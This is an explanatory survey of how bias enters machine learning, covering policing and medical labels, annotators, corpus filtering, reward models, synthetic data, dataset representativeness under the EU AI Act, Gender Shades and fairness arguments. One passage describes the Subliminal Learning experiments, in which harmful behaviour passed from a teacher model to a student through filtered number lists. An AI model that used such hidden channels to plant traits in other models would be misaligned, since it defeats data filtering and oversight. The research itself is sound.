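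The gap can also grow while residents' behaviour stays the same. If the police respond to the records by moving officers from B to A, detection might rise to 80 per cent in A and fall to 10 per cent in B, which would make the recorded rates 8 and 1 per cent. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied a published predictive policing algorithm to drug arrests in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, though survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

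Police prejudice could cause unequal detection, but so could where a force deploys its officers. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which skews US crime data against Black citizens. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study in Seattle, where the concentration of police led to more arrests of Black than of white people who delivered drugs. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, however, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) found that the size and direction of racial differences in arrests for violent crimes in 16 US states depended on the kind of crime.

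When police detect crime unequally, giving a model an extra feature can make its predictions worse. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but police detect 60 per cent of offences in the first person's neighbourhood and 30 per cent in the second's. The first has probably committed about five offences and the second about ten. But any new offence by the first person is twice as likely to lead to an arrest, so a model trained on arrests may give her a higher risk score if it is given her neighbourhood. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a feature worsens predictions of the real outcome (here, offending) if, among people who are otherwise alike, it correlates with that outcome in one direction and with the label (here, arrest) in the other. They illustrate this with 25,918 felony cases, using simulated offences because nobody records the true ones.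 Leaving out the neighbourhood helped only when they assumed that people in heavily policed areas offended less than others with the same age and arrest record.

Researchers can sometimes measure what medical records miss. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) used data on 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood when they joined. Of those whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19 per cent had no record of the disease, and for anaemia the share was 62 per cent. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer of the unrecorded cases than models trained on the blood tests.

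Among participants whose blood tests were in the anaemic range, 57 per cent of non-white participants already had anaemia on their medical record, compared with 36 per cent of white participants. Prejudice against minorities would suggest the reverse. If anaemia were equally common in both groups, the records would make it look almost 60 per cent more common among non-white people. Jeong and colleagues found some evidence that diabetes, by contrast, was recognised more slowly in non-white participants after adjusting for other differences. Correcting every medical dataset on the assumption that doctors overlook minorities would therefore make some of them worse.

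### People who label the data

When no institution has recorded the labels a model needs, developers often pay people to supply them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators of two widely used datasets were more likely to label tweets with features of African American English as offensive or abusive. A model trained on one of these datasets wrongly flagged 46 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9 per cent of those in English associated with white speakers. The researchers calculated these rates by treating the annotators' labels as correct, so the rates exclude harmless tweets that annotators had labelled offensive.

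The researchers also had new annotators judge tweets in African American English. They told some annotators the tweet's probable dialect, or asked them to consider the author's likely race. Annotators given either prompt were less likely to call the tweets offensive than those who saw only the text. Some of the original labels may therefore have come from ignorance. An annotator who doesn't know that a word is friendly in one dialect and insulting in another can mislabel it without disliking anyone, and instructions can correct the mistake.

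Annotators' prejudice still plays a part in how they label text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) measured annotators' beliefs as well as their ratings. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A dataset that keeps only the majority label for each tweet hides these differences between annotators.

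Developers now often use language models instead of human annotators, but Törnberg's experiments showed that these models also mark down African American English. A developer who used their answers as labels would pass on associations from the models' training text.

### Filtering

Web pages contain spam, pornography and broken text, so developers filter them before pretraining. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) examines C4, a collection of 156 billion tokens that Google made from a web crawl. Google's filter deleted every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. The list included sexual words that gay people also use to describe themselves and their lives.

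The filter removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2 per cent in English associated with white speakers. Among identity terms, words for sexual orientations such as "gay" and "lesbian" were the most likely to occur in deleted pages. The researchers read samples of deleted pages containing these two words and found that 36 per cent of those with "gay" and 22 per cent of those with "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. When they grouped 100,000 deleted documents by topic, only 31 per cent fell into groups with largely sexual content.

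A filter can have this effect without a word list. To select text for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to score pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this kind of filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. It did not reliably score accurate news sources above inaccurate ones.

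Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in those reports. Filters that reduced harmful content also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. Developers may have chosen these filters to protect the same groups. A filter that deletes insults against gay people may also delete a support forum where gay people discuss those insults, and a model trained on the remaining pages will learn less about both.

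### What people write down

Even unfiltered text is a poor sample of the world, because people tend to write down what seems worth mentioning. Writers mention that a nurse is male more often than they mention that a nurse is female, so a model that counted only explicit mentions could estimate that most nurses are men. Text also reflects its writers' opinions and the unconscious habits they share.

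Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured such associations in word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers for each word, and a program chooses the numbers so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. The program in this study had learned from 840 billion tokens of web text. For each word *w*, the researchers calculated

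*s*(*w*) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words.

Suppose one name has an average similarity of 0.30 to words like "love" and 0.10 to words like "filth", while another has 0.15 and 0.20. Subtracting the second number from the first gives them scores of 0.20 and −0.05, so the first name has more pleasant associations. To compare two sets of names, the researchers took the difference between their average scores and divided it by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result can range from −2 to 2. It was 1.50 for flowers compared with insects, and 1.41 for names common among white Americans compared with names common among Black Americans.

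Some of the associations matched facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women working in it. The same calculation therefore detects a harmless preference for flowers, a racial prejudice and a fact about the labour market, and nothing in the embedding distinguishes them.

These embeddings are now old technology, but newer models have picked up similar distortions, including some with no basis in fact. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) compares a stereotype with US census data, which show no systematic age gap between working women and men. In about 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles. Nine language models trained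 on internet text had the same association. The gap was widest for jobs with high status and pay.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to write and evaluate CVs. It made women younger and less experienced than men, and gave its highest ratings to older men. In a separate experiment, 459 people searched Google for images of occupations. The images strengthened their age and gender stereotypes and affected whom they preferred to hire. If thousands of photographers and editors each choose a slightly younger woman because they expect more people to click on her picture, the collection will make women in senior jobs look younger than they are, even if no photographer or editor believes that these women are young.

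### Preference data and reward models

After pretraining, developers use raters' choices between answers to train a reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American and mainstream American English. The models' scores agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. The models also frequently gave that version a lower reward, and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English. Training a chatbot on such rewards would teach it to answer these users in mainstream English.

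A small preference among raters can become a near-total preference in the finished model. Suppose raters see two equally good answers and choose the one in standard English 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they think it more professional. By the usual formula for reward models, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, but add a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

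new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap/β).

If the model originally wrote each version half the time and β is 1, it will write standard English 60 per cent of the time, the same rate at which the raters preferred it. At β = 0.1, a typical setting, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it will write standard English 98 per cent of the time. The developers' choice of β therefore greatly amplifies the raters' mild preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse.

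Reward models can also penalise the mention of a group. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Some models were biased against words for identity groups. The researchers suggest this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If raters often reject answers that insult a group, the reward model may learn to penalise the group's name as well as the insult.

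Some of a reward model's preferences come from the pretrained language model that developers usually build it from, rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The Llama versions preferred words about agency, such as achieving things for oneself, while the Gemma versions preferred words about communion, such as caring for others. The difference remained when the researchers trained both on identical preference data. A company that hired perfectly impartial raters could therefore still get a reward model biased by the web text used in pretraining.

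### Model output as training data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which can strengthen a skew with each round. If a model follows "the nurse said that" with "she" 80 per cent of the time and "he" the rest, the odds of "she" are 4 to 1. When generating text, developers often lower a setting called temperature to make the writing more predictable by favouring likely words. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 16 to 1, so "she" appears in 94 per cent of the new sentences. A second model that learned from these sentences and generated text in the same way would write "she" 99.6 per cent of the time. The skew grows even if no one involved holds a prejudice about nurses. In practice, developers mix generated text with human text and filter it, which slows the drift or may prevent it.

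Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through data in which a reader would see no trace of it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a plain list of numbers, they trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the teacher's lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

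Harmful traits passed on the same way. The researchers used a teacher that gave harmful advice after training on insecure computer code, and deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Its student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

This can happen because the student and the teacher share the same starting weights. Let δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix *J* describe how small changes in weights alter a model's outputs. For a small δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*δ, even on lists of numbers. In the simplest case, one small training step of size η that makes the student imitate those outputs changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this change and δ is

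δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η|*J*δ|²,

which cannot be negative. So learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can move the student towards the teacher in everything else too, but never away from it.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers did not carry the trait in a form that any model could learn. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect is also fragile and that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses it. These experiments tested preferences for particular animals and a general tendency to give harmful answers, not prejudice against a group. But the derivation does not depend on what the trait is. If a developer trains a model on answers from a prejudiced model with the same base, deleting the prejudiced answers may therefore not stop the new model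 from learning the prejudice.

### Is bias only in the data?

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared the output of a program that sharpens blurry photographs. The program had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same program trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote the same year that learning algorithms are "just complex mathematical formulas that know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status".

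In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) show that it is awkward to hold that algorithms cannot be biased while also thinking, as many AI researchers do, that human minds are algorithms. Together, these views imply that people cannot be biased. Bridewell et al. avoid this conclusion by making the narrower claim that a general learning algorithm has no *social* bias before it processes any data. However, it always has an inductive bias.

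In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) argues that whether an algorithm can be biased depends partly on what "algorithm" means. A formula alone is not biased, but an entire hiring system clearly can be. Stinson uses the word for a set of rules for a particular task, and holds that such rules can be biased even when the data are not. In 2020, for example, Toronto-area school boards sorted pupils into online classes by surname and then ran short of teachers. Children with surnames at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and most of those whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have removed the bias, which came from the sorting rule.

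After the pandemic cancelled Britain's final school exams in 2020, the authorities used a model to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. If no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not give it to anyone there, however good their work. The adjustment tended to hurt pupils at state schools in poor areas and help those at private schools. Stinson argues that the exam records were complete and probably less biased than teachers' grades, and that the fault lay in tying each pupil's grade so closely to the school's past results.

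Someone who agrees with LeCun could answer that the bias belonged to the people who chose these rules rather than to the algorithm. Stinson replies that this confuses where a bias is located with who is responsible for it. The authorities may be to blame for the exam model, but an engineer would find the fault in the model's rules, not in the exam records.

K-means, a standard grouping method that Stinson uses as an example, can serve a smaller group worse even without any history of injustice. Suppose a company wants to place two clinics along a road. Fifty members of group A live at kilometre 0 and fifty at kilometre 10, while all five members of group B live at kilometre 20. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances to the nearest clinic, so it puts one clinic at kilometre 0 and the other at 10.9. Everyone in A lives within a kilometre of a clinic, but everyone in B is 9.1 kilometres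 away. If the company instead minimises the average squared distance for whichever group is worse off, the second clinic moves to kilometre 15.9. Group B is then 4.1 kilometres from it, and half of group A is 5.9 kilometres away.

The map is the same in both cases, and it is complete and accurate. The company could defend either plan, but it cannot say that the data determined the choice. So LeCun's claim is false as a general rule, although he may have been right about the photographs. The narrower claim of Bridewell and colleagues still holds because the clinic program contains no opinion about either group, even though it can repeatedly favour large groups over small ones across different maps.

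Ferrara (2026) similarly argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that inequality in networks can come from how a goal interacts with the pattern of connections. For example, a navigation app that sends everyone down the fastest street can take customers away from the shops on every other street, even if its map and travel times are perfect.

### How training amplifies a skew

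A model's output can be more skewed than its training data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label who was doing what in photographs. Women were the cooks in 67 per cent of the training images of cooking, but the model identified the cook as a woman in 84 per cent of the test images.

Training a model for accuracy is enough to cause this amplification. Suppose 67 per cent of the cooks in the training images are women, and the model cannot make out a cook's face. If it guesses "woman" at random 67 per cent of the time, it will be right in 0.67² + 0.33² of cases, or 56 per cent. If it always guesses "woman", it will be right 67 per cent of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model towards guessing "woman" whenever the image is unclear. Hall and colleagues found in 2022 that amplification in image classifiers occurs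 mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the thing the model is supposed to identify.

Some apparent amplification comes from comparing a model's output with poorly matched training examples. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) compared images from the generator Stable Diffusion with its training data and at first found that the model exaggerated the gender imbalance in many occupations. But training captions often mention a person's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job, whereas a user may ask only for "an engineer". When the paper compared the generated images with training examples whose captions resembled the prompts, much of the amplification disappeared.

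Developers still cannot reliably train a model to produce a chosen demographic mix. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Giving the training images the same share of women is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves the target. Companies have therefore tended to adjust the output after training. When DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. According to Biderman and colleagues, this made the pictures more varied but left the model's underlying bias unchanged.

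## What it means for data to be representative

People who ask for representative training data don't all want the same thing. Some want the data to mirror a population, so that a group that makes up a tenth of the population supplies a tenth of the examples. Others want coverage, meaning enough examples of every group for a model to learn from. People may also use the word to ask that the finished model work equally well for each group.

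*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the idea that a sample should mirror the population to the statistician Anders Kiaer, who argued in the 1890s that a sample could be an "approximate miniature" of a country. Some of his colleagues thought this dangerous, and one objected that calculation could not replace the observation of facts. Kiaer's side won, but a sample that matches the population's proportions exactly can still include too few people from a small group for a bank to learn much about them.

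### A sample of 1,000

Suppose 90 per cent of a population belongs to group A and 10 per cent to group B, and 90 per cent of each group would repay a loan. A bank draws a proportional sample of 1,000 people, 900 from A and 100 from B. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of people sampled. For A this is √(0.9 × 0.1/900), or 1 percentage point. For B it is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points, so the bank could easily estimate B's repayment rate at 84 or 96 per cent.

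If the bank draws 500 people from each group instead, the standard error is 1.3 points for both. But the sample no longer mirrors the population, which matters if the groups repay at different rates. If only 60 per cent of B would repay, the true rate for the population is 87 per cent, while the sample average is 75 per cent. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) warns of the same problem in any sample designed strictly for coverage.

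The bank can correct its overall estimate by weighting each group by its share of the population: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87. The statistician Jerzy Neyman helped to establish such designs in 1934. As Chasalow and Levy point out, he applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling, not to the sample, so a lopsided sample can come from a representative method. However, the equal sample gives a less precise estimate for the whole population. If both groups repay at 90 per cent, the standard error of that estimate is 1.2 points with the equal sample and 0.95 with the proportional one. For a standard error of 1 point in each group, the bank would need 1,800 people if it sampled the groups equally and 9,000 if it sampled them in proportion to the population.

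According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to ask that data follow the prescribed distribution of operating conditions and, separately, that it cover pairs of those conditions. Fog at night, for example, may be so rare that data matching ordinary flights would contain hardly any of it, but pilots need the system to work then too.

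No sample can match a population in every respect. In a town where half the people are women and half of each sex is over 60, a sample of 50 young women and 50 old men would have the right share of women and of people over 60, but it would contain no old women. Whoever builds a dataset therefore has to decide which traits and combinations of traits it should match.

### Enough examples and equal performance

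Equal numbers of examples from each group do not guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose again that 90 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B repay, and that nothing in the bank's records separates those who repay from those who default. The most accurate model will then predict repayment for everyone. Its predictions will be correct for 90 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B, whether the bank has 500 examples from each group or five million. To do better for B, the bank needs different information about its applicants.

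A model can also work about as well for a group when that group is left out of its training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes eight comparisons on standard datasets, on topics such as income, reoffending and chest X-rays. The researchers measured how much more often a model correctly identified positive cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data significantly widened this gap in only two of the eight comparisons. Changing all of that group's positive labels to negative significantly widened it in six. For the X-rays, the gap between men and women was 1 percentage point with the original data, 6 points with the women removed, and 48 points with every woman who had a disease relabelled as healthy.

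These results make sense if the same features predict the outcome in the same way for both groups, because a model can then learn about B from A. That assumption is less plausible for speech, where a model trained without examples of an accent may fail to recognize words spoken in it. The results also come from a few datasets and mostly simple models. Still, they show that adding people with bad labels can be worse than leaving them out. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, omitting the group gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs.

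Coverage matters in test data even when a model can learn without it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that a test set must represent the people on whom developers will use the model, or the scores will not indicate how well the model will perform. But a test set that matches the proportions of that population may include too few people from small groups to check how the model treats them. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups in a test of 1,000 people, with 900 from A and 100 from B. Chance alone could produce a gap of 6 points. A subgroup with 1 per cent of the population would supply only ten people, and the standard error of its accuracy would be 9.5 points. Ferrara calls this a "no-power zone", where an auditor has too little data to detect unfairness, so finding no significant gap is poor evidence that the model treats the subgroup well.

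### Which population?

A bank that wants its data to represent a population could choose its past borrowers, the adults who live in its city now, or the people who will apply at the branches it opens next year. If group B makes up 5 per cent of the first population, 30 per cent of the second and 60 per cent of the third, a dataset that matches one will badly misrepresent the others. The future applicants are usually the population that matters for the bank's decisions, and the hardest to know about. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

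Web text raises the same problem on a much larger scale. English accounted for a little under half of the pages in the 2024 archives of Common Crawl, a public collection that many developers use, although fewer than one person in five speaks it. English text is also unevenly spread across countries. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined the C4 collection in 2021 and found that computers in the United States hosted about 51 per cent of its pages. India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only about 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States. Hosting is a rough guide to authorship, since an Indian newspaper may rent an American server, but such arrangements are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

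An unfiltered crawl might represent the public web fairly well but represent the people alive today poorly. To match the world's speakers, a developer would have to discard a great deal of English or find text in other languages that nobody has put online. A developer building a chatbot for farmers in Kenya needs enough good Swahili text, regardless of Swahili's share of the web or of the world's speakers. How much is enough depends partly on how well the model can apply what it learned from English, so the share of Swahili in the data does not alone determine how well the chatbot will serve the farmers.

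### The European Union's requirement

The EU's AI Act ties the choice of population to a system's use. Article 10(3) covers the data used to train, validate (compare versions during development) and test high-risk systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups on whom the system will be used. Datasets may meet these conditions individually or in combination. Article 10(4) adds that the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires. Data that accurately represents American job applicants would therefore be a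 weak basis for a hiring program in Portugal.

The phrase "sufficiently representative" in Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act lets developers either match the population's proportions or include enough examples of each group, as long as they can justify the choice. Article 10(3) does not require equal accuracy for every group, but Article 10(2) requires developers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and address them. Recital 67, an explanatory passage quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), applies the same quality conditions to labels. Labels matter because a hospital could have a perfectly proportional set of patients and still underestimate the needs of Black patients by using the cost of care as its label.

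Lawyers can find the standard hard to apply. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a legal expert who doubted that one system complied with Article 10 still rated its compliance 2 rather than 1, because the article "has few brightline requirements". A planned European standard, prEN 18284, is meant to define measures of representativeness, according to the *Artificial Intelligence* project page of DIN, Germany's standards body.

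The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

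### Gender Shades and its sequels

The best-known example of unequal accuracy concerns programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rates among the three programs were:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
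| Lighter skin | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| Darker skin | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Older tests could easily miss such a gap. *Gender Shades* reports that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one existing benchmark and 86.2 per cent of another. On the second, a program that misclassified 1 per cent of lighter-skinned people and 20 per cent of darker-skinned people would still be about 96 per cent accurate overall. Buolamwini and Gebru exposed the problem by balancing their photographs by sex and skin type instead of matching the proportions in a population.

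Many people blamed the gap on training sets with too few darker-skinned women. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) at IBM, which made one of the programs, looked for a more exact cause in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They tested a newer version of IBM's program on a similar set of photographs, and it misclassified 17.5 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 1.5 per cent of any other group. They then digitally lightened the women's skin and changed nothing else. Among 212 darker-skinned women, one lightening method corrected only five classifications and another corrected nine. Skin colour by itself was therefore not the main cause.

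The gap remained when the researchers cropped out the hair and used other classifiers, although hair had looked like a better explanation because 29 of the 33 misclassified women had short hair. The researchers also trained a model on photographs of celebrities and searched for the smallest parts of a face that would lead it to classify the face as female. These were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. The researchers suggested that the model had learned from celebrities, who wear more make-up in photographs than most people do, and that differences in facial structure between women of African and European descent also played a part.

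The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which presents make-up as the cause that researchers found. The researchers examined a model they had built themselves, and said only that celebrity photographs could explain what it had learned. Still, the experiment shows how a training set could be half women and yet include few who look like the women the model will be used on. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reports that commercial programs could not classify non-binary people at all. Adding photographs of non-binary people will not fix this if the only labels are "male" and "female".

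Make-up and hair also affect face recognition, where a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) examines why programs fail to match women's photographs more often than men's. When the researchers selected test images in which the face filled a similar share of the picture for both sexes, the gap shrank and sometimes reversed. A gap remained among Asian celebrities, and balancing make-up as well narrowed it but did not close it. The researchers changed only the test images, so unequal numbers of men and women in the training data cannot fully explain the gap.

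The companies named in *Gender Shades* substantially reduced their error gaps after its publication, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Other programs still have such gaps. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that gender classifiers misclassified women more often than men on AI-generated faces. One of them, InsightFace, correctly classified 76.2 per cent of faces generated as "intelligent" women and only 32.8 per cent of those generated as "unintelligent" women. The image generator may have caused some of these errors, since a generated face has no self-reported gender to check the results against.

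In 2019, NIST, the US standards agency, found that false match rates in face recognition often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. NIST also tests programs that estimate age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the company Innovatrics has reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

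### Error or unfairness?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether unequal accuracy is merely an error or also unfair, and suggests that the answer may depend on the cause. A developer who used celebrity photographs because they were easy to collect may simply have been careless. But if women wear more make-up in public because of unjust expectations about their looks, a program that fails to recognise them without it adds to their burden.

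The consequences of a face recognition error may matter more than its cause. Patrick Grother of NIST says a missed match on a phone "might be merely an inconvenience", because the owner can try again, but a false match in a search of many photographs can make an innocent person a suspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to such mistakes as of March 2026. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant.

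Woodruff would have a complaint even if the program were equally inaccurate for everyone, and part of it is against the police, who had the video. Customers of Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, could also complain of unequal treatment. The chain used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and false matches were more common in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Regulators banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years.

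Equal accuracy alone would not resolve these complaints. Suppose a program is accurate for 99 per cent of group A and 97 per cent of group B. Its developer could close the gap by lowering accuracy to 95 per cent for both groups, but this would leave everyone worse off. Lazar and Stone would call the original program unfair to group B if that group was disadvantaged and a few thousand better photographs could have closed the gap instead.

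## Accurate data about an unjust world

A bank can have accurate records on everyone and still lend much less to one group. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* describes such a case, called Bank Loan, in which a bank's algorithm grants fewer loans to an ethnic minority, group B, than to the majority. The gap disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of B do worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and jobs, and they are less likely to repay as a result.

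Suppose that 80 of the 100 applicants from the majority, group A, have a high income, compared with 40 of the 100 from group B, and that the bank lends to 90 per cent of high earners and 30 per cent of low earners in both groups. It would approve 78 people from A (72 high earners and 6 low earners) and 54 from B (36 and 18). The overall gap is 24 percentage points, but there is no gap among people with the same income. If 95 per cent of high earners and 70 per cent of low earners in both groups would repay, then 90 per cent of applicants from A would repay, compared with 80 per cent from B.

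### Two arguments about one bank

Someone who thinks the model is unbiased can argue as follows:

1. A lending model is biased only if it misjudges a group's chances of repaying, or treats people with the same chances differently because of their group.
2. This model judges both groups correctly and treats people with the same chances alike.
3. So it is not biased.

An opponent can reply:

1. A lending model is biased if its use makes an unjust disadvantage worse.
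2. Members of B have less money because of injustice.
3. The model refuses more of them for that reason, which leaves them with less wealth still.
4. So it is biased.

Both sides can accept every figure about the bank but disagree about the standard in the first premise. Each version of that standard has a counterexample. The first would clear a lender who chooses an accurate test in order to exclude B. The second would condemn far too much. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* gives the example of Taylor Swift, whose ticket sales may widen unjust inequalities because she has benefited from racism and other prejudices. Few people would conclude that she shouldn't sell tickets.

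The disappearance of the gap is also not enough evidence for the second premise of the first argument. The bank would lend to low earners in A and B at the same rate even if 70 per cent of those in A and 85 per cent of those in B would repay, and it would then be underrating those in B. Only repayment records could reveal this, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. In the Bank Loan case, the model is accurate by stipulation.

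A defender of the bank might say that the two arguments concern different questions. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of a distribution, and holds that procedural fairness depends on a single formal criterion. If so, the bank's procedure could be fair even though B's poverty is unjust, but the bank would still have to decide whether to keep using it.

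### Two assumptions about what the data show

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace many disputes about fairness to assumptions that the data cannot confirm. They distinguish the trait a decision-maker cares about from the measurement she has. For instance, a college may want applicants with grit but see only their scores on a questionnaire. The paper calls a decision fair if people who are similar in the real trait receive similar outcomes.

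Suppose Ana and Ben have equal grit, but a questionnaire scores Ben 10 points lower. A college that treats similar scores similarly may admit only Ana. To guarantee fairness, the college has to assume that measurement hardly changes the difference between any two people. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "what you see is what you get". Their other assumption, "we're all equal", is that two groups have similar abilities for the task, so a gap between the groups' scores comes from the measurement. A college that accepts this assumption can avoid discrimination by admitting both groups at the same rate. But if the scores were accurate, equal rates could mean admitting a member of one group and rejecting an equally able member of the other.

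The data cannot settle which assumption is true because

observed gap = real gap + distortion.

If group B scores 10 points lower on average, the real gap could be 10 points with no distortion, or zero with a distortion of 10. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes the same point about reoffending. The true rates typically can't be measured, so anyone who reasons about them has to make an assumption. The real gap could also be 6 points and the distortion 4. It would then be false both that there is no distortion and that there is no real gap, so rejecting one assumption is no reason to accept the other.

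Better measurements sometimes help, as blood tests did for undiagnosed diabetes. They seem unnecessary in Bank Loan, where we already know that members of B are less likely to repay. If the bank cares about an applicant's present chance of repaying, the groups are not equal. But if it cares about how reliably she would have repaid with the same schooling and wages, the groups may be exactly alike, and her bank statements distort the comparison. The repayment records are the same either way, so the bank cannot use them to decide which of these traits it ought to care about.

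One could also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy without believing it, on the ground that nobody should lose out because of circumstances they did not choose. This avoids a doubtful factual claim, but it doesn't raise the wages of people who earn too little to repay the loan.

### Compounding an injustice

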